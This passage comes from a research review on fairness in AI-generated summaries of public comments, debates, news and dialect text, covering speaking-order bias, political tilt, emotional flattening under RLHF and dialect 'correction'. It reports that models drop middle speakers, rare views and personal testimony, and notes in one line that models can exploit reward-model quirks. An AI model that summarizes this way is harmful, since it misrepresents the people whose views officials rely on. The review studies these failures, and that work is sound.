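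The true gap could be larger or smaller, because DeliberationJudge predicted these scores and nobody asked the people whose opinions were lost. A model that predicts ratings imperfectly tends to bunch its predictions around the average, which would hide part of a real difference. It might also give unusual opinions low scores whatever the summary contains. Picking groups at random can't rule that out, because the opinions in those groups aren't unusual as a whole. There were also no human-written summaries for comparison, so a careful civil servant might have left the same gap.

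### Who gets lost in a parliamentary debate

In a debate, it matters who made a point as well as whether the summary includes it. Cunningham and colleagues studied 1,242 speeches by 708 members of the European Parliament in 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, a period for which official English translations exist. Five models summarized the debates: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Another model extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker, and the researchers used BERTScore to compare that with the original speech, calling the result fidelity. A speaker who is missing from the summary scores about 0. Three experts checked the extraction for 30 speakers and found it 96% accurate.

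The researchers fitted a curve to show how fidelity changed with speaking order:

log-odds of fidelity = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

Here x is 0 at the start of the debate and 1 at the end. For Claude Sonnet 4, the three coefficients are −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311. Halfway through the debate, the sum is −0.174 − 2.205 + 0.828 = −1.551. The fidelity score is then 1 / (1 + e^1.551) = 0.17, compared with 0.46 at the start. The table shows the same calculation for every model, first for a summary written in one pass and then for a pipeline that the researchers designed to reduce the problem.

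| Model | One pass: start / middle / end | Two-level pipeline: start / middle / end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

These differences are much larger than any in DeliberationBank, although the two scales aren't directly comparable. The Claude models favoured people who spoke early. The small open models represented all speakers poorly and left out many of the middle ones. The opening speeches may deserve some extra attention, because European Parliament debates usually start with the people presenting the proposal and the party groups' lead speakers. But GPT-5's summaries of the same debates covered speakers almost evenly, so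 the content of the speeches can't explain most of the difference.

Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on the order bias, and it made GPT-5's summaries worse. On the fitted curve, fidelity at the start of a debate fell from 0.50 without the instruction to 0.32 with it. Fidelity also fell for speakers in the middle.

The two-level pipeline worked better. The model first summarized each speech under fixed headings: the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals. It then wrote one summary of all the positions, another of all the arguments and so on, and finally merged these into a single text. This flattened the curve for every model, but part of the improvement came at the expense of early speakers. With Claude Sonnet 4, the middle of the debate gained 0.09 and the start lost 0.08.

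A simpler pipeline, which went straight from the separate speeches to the final text, was less reliable. With Phi-4, it raised fidelity to speeches at the end of the debate from 0.19 to 0.55, but fidelity to those in the middle stayed at 0.08.

Language also mattered, though less than speaking order. Cunningham and colleagues ranked languages by their number of Wikipedia articles, as a rough guide to how much of each was in the models' training data. The models summarized speakers of languages with fewer articles less faithfully. The researchers had expected official English translations to remove this gap, but it remained. One possible reason is that the Parliament often translated speeches through a third language, losing some of the meaning before the text reached the models. Another is that the software that scored the summaries handles small languages less well, so part of the gap may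 be measurement error. The pipeline that helped the middle speakers mostly didn't reduce the language gap.

Both Claude models represented left-of-centre speakers more completely than others. Phi-4 had a similar tilt, but it became visible only after the pipeline stopped the model from ignoring the middle of the debate. This is an inclusion bias, because the difference was in how much of a speech the summary included, not in how much the model made up.

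The evidence for political favouritism is weaker than the evidence for an effect of speaking order, because the party comparison adjusts for when people spoke but not for how long they spoke or what they said. If members of one group gave shorter speeches with clearer proposals, a neutral summarizer would capture more of what they said. Testing the same speech under different party labels would separate favouritism from differences in the speeches.

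### Left, right and centre in the news

Research on news summaries gives a less clear picture of political lean. *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2025) drew on a collection of 20,344 US articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Several well-known models leaned towards the Democrats, by at most 9.49% on gun control and 6.14% on healthcare.

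The 2026 news study by Huang and colleagues found both left and right leans in AI summaries. They tested 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on 181 events, each with about four articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. In one test they gave the models equal numbers of articles from each group and used a classifier to estimate the political lean of the summaries. An even summary would be about 33% each left, centre and right.

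| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 41% | 21% | 38% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 31% | 20% | 50% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 27% | 22% | 51% |

All 13 models gave the centre too little, between 4% and 22%. Some of this may come from the classifier, which was trained on news articles but was applied here to short summaries. The source articles are also labelled by outlet, so a plain factual report from a left-leaning newspaper counts as left. Still, the model families differ on identical articles, and flawed labels wouldn't easily produce that difference.

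Larger models weren't reliably fairer. Across five measures, the middle sizes tended to do best: 12 billion parameters for Gemma, 8 billion for Llama and 7 billion for Qwen. The largest of the 13 models is much smaller than today's leading models, so these results aren't evidence about those. DeliberationBank did include leading models of 2025. Larger versions of Qwen3 generally scored higher overall, but the minority gap fell within the same narrow band for all 18 models.

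Which model counts as fairest also depends on the standard. Huang and colleagues measured how far each summary was from giving left, centre and right equal space, and how far it was from the mix in the source articles. The two models closest to equal space, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were the two furthest from the source mix.

Fairness prompts had mixed effects. One with step-by-step guidance on representing several viewpoints gave the most consistent improvement, while others helped one model family and hurt another. In all three families, fairness prompts also led the models to name fewer of the people, organizations and places in the articles. An official who adds "be balanced" to a prompt could get a more even tone but more omissions.

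An older study, *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2024), found a much clearer tilt to the left, but it tested versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2, which are now mainly of historical interest. The models summarised sets of 20 political tweets. When 75% of the tweets were right-leaning, right-leaning content made up only about 40% to 55% of the summaries. When 75% were left-leaning, left-leaning content made up 63% to 79%. Part of the right's loss came from a general drift towards an even split, which also reduced the left's share with several models, and the rest came from a lean to the left.

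### When order matters

The European Parliament results suggest that an official should worry about which comments come first in the prompt, but other experiments suggest that the problem is minor or absent.

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, with each set presented in all six possible orders. Each set had one article in favour of abortion rights, one against and one neutral. Summaries were slightly closer in meaning to whichever article came first. The difference in BERTScore was 0.02 to 0.04, and position explained 4% to 7% of the variation in that score. Position had no significant effect on measures of shared wording or factual consistency.

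In their news study, Huang and colleagues compared random order with putting a left, centrist or right-leaning article first. None of their 195 statistical tests found a significant difference. In DeliberationBank, GPT-5-Mini and a mid-sized Qwen3 model summarized up to 1,000 opinions at a time, and a test reported in the paper's appendix found that an opinion's place in the list had no consistent effect on its score. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) nevertheless cites the DeliberationBank research as showing that summaries are sensitive to input order. The introduction to the DeliberationBank paper does mention order bias.

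Repetition probably explains much of the disagreement. If a model overlooks opinion number 500, the summary may still include its point because opinion number 20 made it too. News articles about the same event also repeat each other. In the Parliament study, however, a speaker counted as represented only if the summary gave their points under their own name, so it didn't help if another speaker had made the same points. If so, points that only one person makes would be the most likely to be lost because of their position. Nobody has tested this directly, but an experimenter could move a unique comment through a long list and record the positions at which the summary omits it.

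Newer models do seem less sensitive to position, at least when they are given a specific question to answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) hid the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and moved that document around. In English, accuracy varied by 6.8 percentage points for the smallest model and by 2.1 for GPT-5.2. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4's accuracy still varied by 6.2 points. In multiple-choice tests, the position of the right answer had almost no effect on a model that reasoned at length before answering. Good results on these tasks don't guarantee good results in summarizing, which is harder because the model has to decide what is relevant rather than find the answer to a given question.

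### Why models lose these opinions

Frequency may explain part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it. A point that appears in 200 comments has more chances to influence a summary than a rare one, so it is a strong candidate when the summary has room for only ten points. DeliberationBank offers some support for this. The self-described minority was smaller on tariffs (about 11% of respondents) than on AI (about 20%), and the gap was larger on tariffs, which DeliberationBank attributes to the minority's smaller size. But the two questions differ in many other ways, and many people who called themselves a minority had written fairly common opinions and still scored lower. DeliberationBank suggests that these people wrote with less confidence or clarity, and that models overlook hesitant writing.

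The effect of position has a better-tested explanation. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) traces it to the kinds of recall that training rewards. Models trained to recall material from across a long text came to favour the beginning, while those trained mostly to recall recent material came to favour the end. Training on both kinds of task produced the familiar neglect of the middle. On this account, the model can in principle still use the middle of the text. That fits with how much the two-level pipeline helped in the Parliament study, since it had the model read each speech on its own.

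Training on news summaries could also lead models to leave out minority opinions. News stories usually put the main facts first, and a model that learned to summarize from them might learn to discount whatever comes late or from a single source. The closest evidence comes from a 2024 experiment in which Huang and colleagues gave models further training on human-written summaries of tweets about politics and COVID-19. When the input was mostly right-leaning, this training reduced the right's share of the summaries from 52% to 29% for one version of BART, but only from 48% to 45% for the largest T5 model. When the researchers froze most of BART and trained only a small added part, the share rose to 64%. A summarizer's training can therefore change whose opinions it includes, but the idea that news in particular teaches models to drop minority views is still a guess.

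Models may also omit some points because they tend to produce coherent text. "Most residents support the charge because it would clean the air" becomes less coherent if it also has to mention church frescoes. In DeliberationBank, models did better on questions where opinions clustered, such as tipping, than on influencers, where views were scattered. Eleven of the 18 models also did better on two-sided questions than on open ones. But a tendency to omit rare views would produce the same results, because scattered views are also rarer. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding two equally rare points to a set of comments, one that fits the main theme and one that doesn't, and counting how often each appears in the summaries.

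Merging in batches can lose a point that many people make, as in the earlier example of 100 identical complaints spread over 50 batches. In the Parliament study, the pipeline that merged the most gave the most even results, but it first summarized each speech separately under fixed headings, so no speaker had to compete for space at that step. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier research in which summarizing in stages helped with scientific papers, which have a standard structure, and did harm with every other kind of text tested. Their debates also averaged only about 25 speeches. Ten thousand comments would need many more rounds of merging, and a rare point could drop out in any of them.

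### How much space a rare view deserves

Someone could accept all these findings and still see no fault in the summaries. If one person in 1,000 holds a view, a proportional summary would give it a thousandth of the space, which in practice means leaving it out. An official deciding on AI policy probably doesn't need to read about kombucha.

This objection applies strongly to the DeliberationBank gap, because the score reflects how well each person's own opinion is represented, and even a perfectly proportional summary would leave a gap. In the earlier example with 100 comments, every supporter could find their argument in the proportional summary, while most opponents could not. So a gap of 0.0364 doesn't show that rare opinions got less than their proportional share. Showing that would require comparing the gap with the one left by a summary written to be proportional.

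A minister gauging public opinion could accept such a gap, but for an agency that must answer every significant comment, it is a fault even if the summary is perfectly proportional. The objection is also about space, but a rare argument can fit in eight words, as in "One resident reports exhaust damage to church frescoes."

Omissions that depend on speaking order or language are harder to defend, because none of the standards justifies giving a member of parliament less space for speaking in the middle of the debate or in Estonian. A proportional standard could justify giving larger parties more space, but not the tilt in the Claude summaries, which favoured left-of-centre groups even though the largest group was the centre-right European People's Party.

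An agency that wants to keep rare arguments will still want to drop some of them, and outlier detection can't choose which. A comment about brewing kombucha with a chatbot's help and a comment reporting that a tariff has cut off the only supplier of a heart valve part could look equally unusual to the software. Choosing between them requires knowing what the official has to decide.

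## Emotional content

A summary can include a rare comment and still leave out how bad things are for the person who wrote it. Suppose a resident sends this reply to a consultation on flood defences: "Water came up through our floor in January while the children were asleep. It was terrifying. I have carried my mother upstairs twice since then, and the pump on our street won't last another winter. The council should be ashamed."

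An AI summary of a letter about flooding might read, "Residents raised concerns about flooding." It keeps the topic but loses the letter's tone, intensity, urgency and testimony about harm.

Tone is the manner of the writing, such as the anger in "should be ashamed". Intensity is how strongly the writer feels, as in "terrifying". Urgency is how soon someone needs to act, and this writer gives a deadline of next winter. Testimony is the writer's account of what happened, here the water coming through the floor and the two trips upstairs. An engineer could check those events, and they are evidence about the flood defences regardless of how the writer felt.

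A letter can have any of these without the others. A pump engineer's two calm sentences about a cracked bearing might be the most urgent in the pile, while another resident is furious about the colour of the new flood barriers. A summary can also drop a letter's angry tone and keep the rest, as in this sentence: "One resident was terrified when water came through the floor in January, has since carried a parent upstairs twice, and expects the local pump to fail by next winter."

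The word "concerns" also blurs the difference between harm that has happened and harm that people expect. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system used on 2,480 personal accounts from a dispute over school zones in a US district of about 50,000 students. The system first separated "deltas", bad experiences people were already having, from "concerns", worries about the future. The researchers found the distinction too subtle in practice and put both under "concerns". As a result, someone browsing by label could no longer tell whether a child already spent two hours a day on the bus or the parents feared that this would happen.

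The text under those labels kept more of the original accounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined three to five accounts at a time into a short first-person story with links to the original quotations, and the researchers reviewed the results and published 124 of them. The stories kept concrete scenes but gave several people's experiences to a single narrator, so a reader couldn't tell whether five problems had happened to one family or to five. Readers could check by following the links, but only 12% of users opened any, and when the researchers rated 20 stories, they marked the citations as correct only 55% of the time. In a separate experiment, stories based on experiences earned more respect and trust than stories based on opinions, though they didn't change participants' views on diversity in education.

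### What AI browsers do to the news

The largest test of how AI summaries change emotion used news articles, not letters from citizens. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, July 2026) collected 13,777 political articles from 15 US outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. In February and March 2026, it ran every article through the built-in summary features of Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (Copilot) and Perplexity Comet, producing 41,331 summaries.

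GPT-5.2 then rated anger and fear separately in each article and summary as absent, moderate or strong. A smaller classifier, trained on news outlets' Facebook posts, marked each text as negative or not. The researchers compared these labels with a person's labels for 25 articles and their 75 summaries. The results below are averages across the three browsers.

| | Articles with it that got a calmer summary | Articles without it whose summary had it | Agreement with the human coder |
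|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% | 85% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% | 80% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% | 74% |

The browsers often toned anger down and almost never added it. Strong anger became particularly rare. GPT-5.2 found it in 791 articles, but in only 37 of Edge's summaries, 118 of Chrome's and 249 of Comet's. These browsers summarized the same articles, so the choice of browser makes a large difference to how much intensity reaches the reader.

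The two rates for fear are close, but far more articles expressed fear than didn't, so roughly 2,270 articles per browser lost some fear and 360 gained it. To find out how a summary could be more frightening than its source, Xia and colleagues read 70 calm articles for which all three summaries had added fear. The summaries usually kept a threat or criticism and cut the hedges and context around it. In one case, the article first reported that firefighters had a fire under control and then explained how it started. The summaries got the facts right, but they began with the fire breaking out and only later said it was under control.

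GPT-5.2 disagreed with the human coder on about a quarter of the fear ratings, and random errors would create some apparent changes in both directions. Such errors wouldn't easily explain why strong anger became so much rarer, but length might explain part of the drop, since a long article has more room for a furious quotation. The study had no baseline, such as summaries by journalists or extracts of equal length, to show how much of the calming comes from shortening alone.

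It is also unclear how far the numbers apply to consultations. An angry columnist is usually describing other people's troubles, while a resident whose home has flooded is describing their own. The browsers summarized one article at a time, and strong wording probably has more chances to disappear when a consultation tool merges thousands of letters.

For testimony, the more worrying result is the reduction in what Xia and colleagues call personal tone, which covers a writer's opinions, anecdotes and stories about individuals. The browsers reduced it in 72.7% of the articles that had it. Xia and colleagues count this as an improvement in journalistic quality, which is reasonable for a news story padded with opinion, but in a letter to an agency the anecdote may be the evidence. The measure combines opinions with anecdotes, so it can't show which of them the browsers removed.

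Older models also toned down praise. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the most common shift in summaries of Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral. It affected 6% to 7% of summaries by Llama models and GPT-3.5-turbo, and 21% of those by the small Phi-3-mini. A calm summary can still be slanted. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) measured framing, the use of selective emphasis and omission to steer how readers interpret events. Across 27 models, they found that AI news summaries often contained more framing than summaries written by people.

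### The proposed mechanism

One explanation for calmer summaries is that developers train the calm into models by accident. The training method in question is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which for a summarizer works roughly like this:

1. Developers train a model on summaries that people wrote. This is the starting model.
2. People compare pairs of summaries and pick the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices.
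3. Developers adjust the summarizer so that its summaries earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

In the third step, each summary earns

score = reward − β × log(p_new / p_start)

where p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the new model and the starting model give to that summary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over many summaries, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart the two models are. Without the penalty, a model can learn to exploit quirks of the reward model and write bad summaries that score well.

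Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, argue that this procedure reduces the use of emotional words, an effect they call sentiment drift. People disagree about strong wording (one rater may find "terrifying" vivid and another may find it melodramatic), so neutral wording is a safer way to get a good reward. They attribute most of the loss to the penalty, which discourages rare and unpredictable words, including many emotional ones.

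The first half of this explanation is plausible, but the second half conflicts with the formula. The penalty pulls the model back towards the starting model, which produced more emotional output in the paper's experiments.

A small calculation shows the problem. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) includes the known solution to the RLHF problem, in which the new probability of a summary is proportional to

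p_start × e^(reward / β)

Suppose the starting model describes the flooded resident as "terrified" in 40% of its summaries and "concerned" in 60%, and the reward model scores "concerned" 0.1 higher. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of "concerned" by e^(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7. The odds go from 60:40 to about 163:40, and the share of "terrified" falls to about 20%. A larger β, meaning a stronger penalty, should preserve more uses of "terrified", as the middle column below shows. The right-hand column gives the sentiment variance (the spread of sentiment scores across summaries) that Krasitskii and colleagues measured. It would be close to zero if every summary were neutral.

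| Penalty strength β | "Terrified" in the invented example | Sentiment variance in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 0.210 |
| 0.05 | 8% | 0.184 |
| 0.10 | 20% | 0.121 |
| 0.20 | 29% | 0.073 |

A stronger penalty should make the summaries more like those of the starting model, but by measured variance they become less like them. The penalty could stop a model from adding emotional words that the starting model seldom used, but it can't by itself explain why the model uses fewer of them than it did before. Something else in the training runs may have caused this pattern, but the paper doesn't identify it.

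Krasitskii and colleagues traced how each part of the training objective affected emotional words, and report that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of "negative attribution". In their table, though, 82% is the share of the penalty's own influence that was negative. The equivalent figures are 58% for the reward and 75% for a third component that limits the size of each update. These figures measure how often each part pushed emotional words down, so they don't show which part had the strongest effect.

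The same four researchers had made a similar case in June, in *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026). It used the same two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the same collections of Reddit posts and news stories, so it isn't independent confirmation. In the June paper, the penalty accounts for 62% of all suppression. The variance at the three penalty settings is 0.58, 0.51 and 0.44, several times higher than in August, though a later table in the June paper gives 0.121 for standard RLHF. Both papers conclude that Finnish loses more emotion than English. The June summaries fit that conclusion, with a variance of 0.42 in Finnish and 0.54 in English, but in August Finnish has the higher variance, 0.163 against 0.121.

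The best evidence for the penalty's role comes from relaxing it for emotional words only, which raised variance from 0.121 to between 0.158 and 0.167. The researchers also asked three people to rate 50 pairs of summaries for expressiveness. The average rating was 3.4 for the starting model, 2.1 after RLHF, and 2.9 with the penalty relaxed. The papers therefore give some support to the claim that preference training made these summaries flatter, but much weaker support to the claim that the penalty was the main cause.

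Research on the variety of models' output also suggests that the penalty isn't the cause. In *SuperHF* (2023), a model trained with no KL penalty ended up writing very similar texts, while one with a strong penalty stayed almost as varied as the original. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise reports that variety increased with a stronger penalty. Variety isn't the same as emotion, since a model could write many different summaries that are all calm, but these results fit the formula and make the reward a more likely cause. Researchers could test that directly by giving a reward model pairs of summaries that differ only in emotional wording and checking which it scores higher.

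Better evidence that later training mutes strong feeling comes from fiction. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, cut off 3,023 *New Yorker* stories partway and had four successive versions of the open model OLMo 32B continue them. The earliest version put conflict in about 47% of sentences, compared with 20% in the human originals. By the final version, conflict had fallen to 7.5%, and neutral sentences had risen from 13% to 45%, compared with 29% in the originals. Sadness and warmth changed much less.

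The size of this effect depends on the model. Li and colleagues also compared the raw and finished versions of three other models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Human writers put conflict, surprise or curiosity in 41% of sentences, compared with 39% for the finished Qwen, 35% for Llama, 33% for Gemma and only about 20% for OLMo. The study doesn't identify which part of the training was responsible, and it had the models continue stories, which is a very different task from summarizing a letter.

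### Why revised essays became more emotional

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models add emotional words to the texts they edit, which suggests that preference training doesn't simply remove emotion. Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. They counted words that a standard dictionary links to emotions. General revisions by the models increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. When the students revised their own essays, most categories changed by less than 5%.

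The instructions probably explain part of the difference. Someone revising an opinion piece tries to make it more convincing and can add words, and the models doing this used 57% to 90% more adjectives. A summarizer has to cut words, and adjectives are easy to cut because the sentence still works without them. A summarizer also describes the writer's anger instead of expressing it, so "This is a disgrace" becomes "the resident criticized the council".

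The measurements also differ. A dictionary method scores words individually, so "safety", "trust" and "fatal" can all add to the emotional total of a dry paragraph. Xia and colleagues had a model rate how much anger or fear a whole text expressed. The two methods could give opposite results for the same text. A fair comparison would use one model to revise and summarize the same letters, and one method to score the results.

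Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training on human approval might make text more emotional by rewarding what most people find persuasive. This is nearly the opposite of the sentiment-drift account, and neither team has tested its explanation against the other's. Both could be right if raters prefer summaries to be calm and essays to be emotional.

The two studies' findings are closer on personal material. The browsers cut personal tone from most articles that had it, and in the essays, general revisions by the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and removed anecdotes. GPT-5-mini changed one student's phrase "the death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber" to a "fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber". The new version contains an emotional word, "fatal", but no longer mentions the woman. A check on emotional vocabulary would miss this omission, which matters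 more than the number of strong adjectives to an official trying to find out who has been harmed.

### Whether calmer summaries are better

There is a good case for toning down emotional language in public comments. Campaigners know that strong language gets attention, and anyone can now ask a chatbot for 500 outraged letters. If officials respond to outrage, they reward the people most willing to produce it, and people who write politely about serious problems lose out. For news, Xia and colleagues cite research linking partisan coverage to polarization and hostility between parties, and negative coverage to lower well-being and to people giving up on news. Their browsers reduced ideological slant as well as anger, and left 94.7% of neutral articles neutral.

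Calmer wording might help people whose stories officials would otherwise ignore. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) points out that public deliberation often favours formal reasoning, and argues that language models can turn emotional or personal stories into structured arguments that institutions can use. The resident with the flooded floor might get further with "the pump has failed to prevent indoor flooding" than with "the council should be ashamed". However, this argument is about what models could do, and is not evidence of what they keep in practice. The calmer version can help only if it still mentions the water, the date and the mother.

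But officials also need to know how much people care. In the earlier example of a city that wants to charge cars to enter the centre, 550 residents support the charge and 450 oppose it. If most supporters would simply like cleaner air, and 50 of the opponents are carers who would have to give up their jobs, the headcount is a poor guide to the decision. A summary that describes the two groups' letters as "support" and "concerns" makes a mild preference look as serious as losing an income.

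The usual objection is that strong words are a bad measure of strong feeling. Some of the people with the most to lose write in a flat official style because they think that's how one addresses a government, so an official who ranked letters by their adjectives would make mistakes. This is a fair objection to relying on intensity, but it doesn't apply to urgency or testimony, which have content that someone can check. For example, a person who gave up a job to care for a parent has made a sacrifice, however they describe it.

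Calming is also hard to defend as neutral if it affects one side more than the other. In the browser study, 41.2% of pro-Republican articles got a less favourable summary, compared with 34.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Summaries softened criticism of Democrats in 33.3% of cases and criticism of Republicans in 22.6%. Xia and colleagues read a sample and found that much of this difference could come from the articles themselves. For example, criticism of Democrats was more often a side point, and so easier to lose. But Edge softened pro-Republican articles much more than the other browsers did, and was more likely to introduce its summaries of them as "neutral". A consultation tool that did something similar would make one side's supporters look less committed than they are.

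Officials can ask for summaries in a plain tone and still require them to include any strong feeling, reported as a fact about the writer, along with any deadline and any harm the writer describes first-hand. For example, "Twelve residents reported water inside their homes since January, and three described being afraid to sleep downstairs" is calm enough for a briefing, and an official can see from it what to check and how soon.

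## Dialect, occupation and other marks of who is speaking

A letter to an agency usually contains clues about its writer as well as an opinion. Suppose a tenant tells a housing department, "The water is usually brown, and nobody fixes it." The same complaint could arrive in other forms:

- in a dialect: "The water be brown, and ain't nobody fixing it."
- with surface errors: "The watter is usualy brown, and nobody fixs it."
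- with a stated identity: "I am a street vendor. The water is usually brown, and nobody fixes it."

The dialect here is African American English, which is spoken mainly by Black Americans and has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation, as *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) explains. In this dialect, "be" can mark something that happens regularly, so a model that treats "the water be brown" as a mistake for "the water is brown" could leave out that the problem keeps coming back. Misspellings carry no such meaning, so the reader loses nothing if the model corrects them. The writer's job is irrelevant to a comment about the water, though it would matter in one about street-trading licences.

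A model could handle one of these marks well and another badly, so an experiment that adds spelling mistakes to comments doesn't test how the model handles African American English.

### Dialect in summaries of tweets

Research on dialect in summaries began with older programs that only select existing posts. Keswani and Celis (2020), in *Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter*, tested seven of them on collections of 5,000 tweets. They varied the share of tweets in African American English from 8.7% to 90% and repeated each test 50 times. The summaries mostly contained a smaller share of these tweets than the collections did. One program, Hybrid TF-IDF, did better on longer summaries.

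All seven programs gave African American English too small a share of a 50-tweet summary even when it made up more than half of a collection, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Keswani and Celis suggest that the cause is how the programs score tweets. Some of them, for example, score a tweet by how often its words occur, and vocabulary and length differ between dialects. The results also varied by topic. Every program underrepresented African American English in summaries of tweets containing "blessed", but two programs gave it at least 40% of the summary for tweets containing "morning", when it made up only 20% of those tweets.

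These results are now mainly of historical interest, because a program that copies tweets can only include a tweet or leave it out, while a language model can reword a tweet while keeping its point.

*Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (Olabisi and Agrawal, 2024) came closer to current practice by including two chat models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus. For each of 25 topics, the models summarized 90 tweets in five sentences. A third of the tweets were in African American English, a third in language typical of Hispanic users, and a third in language typical of white users. The table shows the cosine similarity between the summaries and each group's tweets, with BART, an older model, for comparison.

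| Model and order of the tweets | White-aligned | African American English | Hispanic-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, shuffled | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5, white-aligned first | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5, African American English first | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Opus, shuffled | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Opus, white-aligned first | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Opus, African American English first | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
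| BART, shuffled | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| BART, white-aligned first | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

When the tweets were shuffled, summaries by both chat models, GPT-3.5 and Claude, were least similar to the tweets in African American English. Putting those tweets first closed the gap for GPT-3.5 but made no difference for Claude. BART's summaries were about equally similar to each group's tweets when the tweets were shuffled, but much more similar to whichever group came first when the tweets were grouped.

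The chat models' gap of 0.05 may not mean they left out more of what these users said. Chat models usually write in standard English, and an embedding can register the change of wording as a change of meaning. The three groups also wrote different tweets, so one group's points may have been harder to summarize. A better test would have a model summarize a set of tweets in African American English and the same tweets in standard English, and compare both summaries with the standard English version.

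### Newer models and dialect

Almost no published research tests how current models summarize dialect. In *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language*, a survey of the field, Joshi (2024) described the work on summarization as limited, and most later studies concern other tasks.

Rewriting is the most relevant of these tasks, because summarizing also involves rewriting a source. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models had to turn African American English into mainstream English and the reverse. The models routinely failed to preserve the meaning and tone of the African American English. Summaries could fail in the same way, but the models in that study are now several generations old.

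*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, on 17,479 real tweets paired with standard English translations. When a text began "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six were more likely to continue it with "I'm going to stay in my room" than "Imma stay in my room". Double negatives like "ain't nobody" were especially likely to trigger this switch to standard English.

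The models also gave the two versions of a tweet different sentiment labels (positive, negative or neutral) in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. Some of those differences could come from faulty translation. To reduce that risk, the researchers translated the tweets back and kept only those whose label stayed the same and whose new version sounded natural to native speakers. For Gemma 3, the share of differing labels fell only from 15% to 13%. An agency that sorts comments by sentiment, as the US Department of Transportation does, could therefore count dialect speakers' comments under the wrong sentiment before anyone writes a summary.

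Training is a possible cause. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models of the kind used in RLHF. The models were 4% less accurate on average with African American English than with mainstream English, and often gave lower scores to matching texts written in it. A summarizer trained with such a reward model would learn to avoid the dialect in its own writing, but would not necessarily leave out content.

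Other studies suggest that the problem extends beyond one dialect and one task, but that its size varies widely. In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026), people rewrote 400 test items in six groups of Vietnamese dialects. Ten models' performance fell by 2.82% on average, but it fell by 6.17% for one group and rose slightly for another. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that all ten models tested associated speakers of African American English with more negative adjectives when the speaker was a possible roommate. A model with such associations might also give a speaker's arguments less weight, but neither study tested summaries.

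### The street vendor and the financial analyst

There is much more evidence on stated identity. Kim and colleagues collected 9,438 comments on two US environmental proceedings, one about the Interior Department's rules for environmental reviews and one about the EPA's repeal of greenhouse gas standards for power plants. They removed duplicates and sampled for variety, leaving 182 comments. They then deleted clues to the writers' identities, checked every comment by hand, and added a new signature and an opening in the form "My name is Mary Miller, and I am a street vendor."

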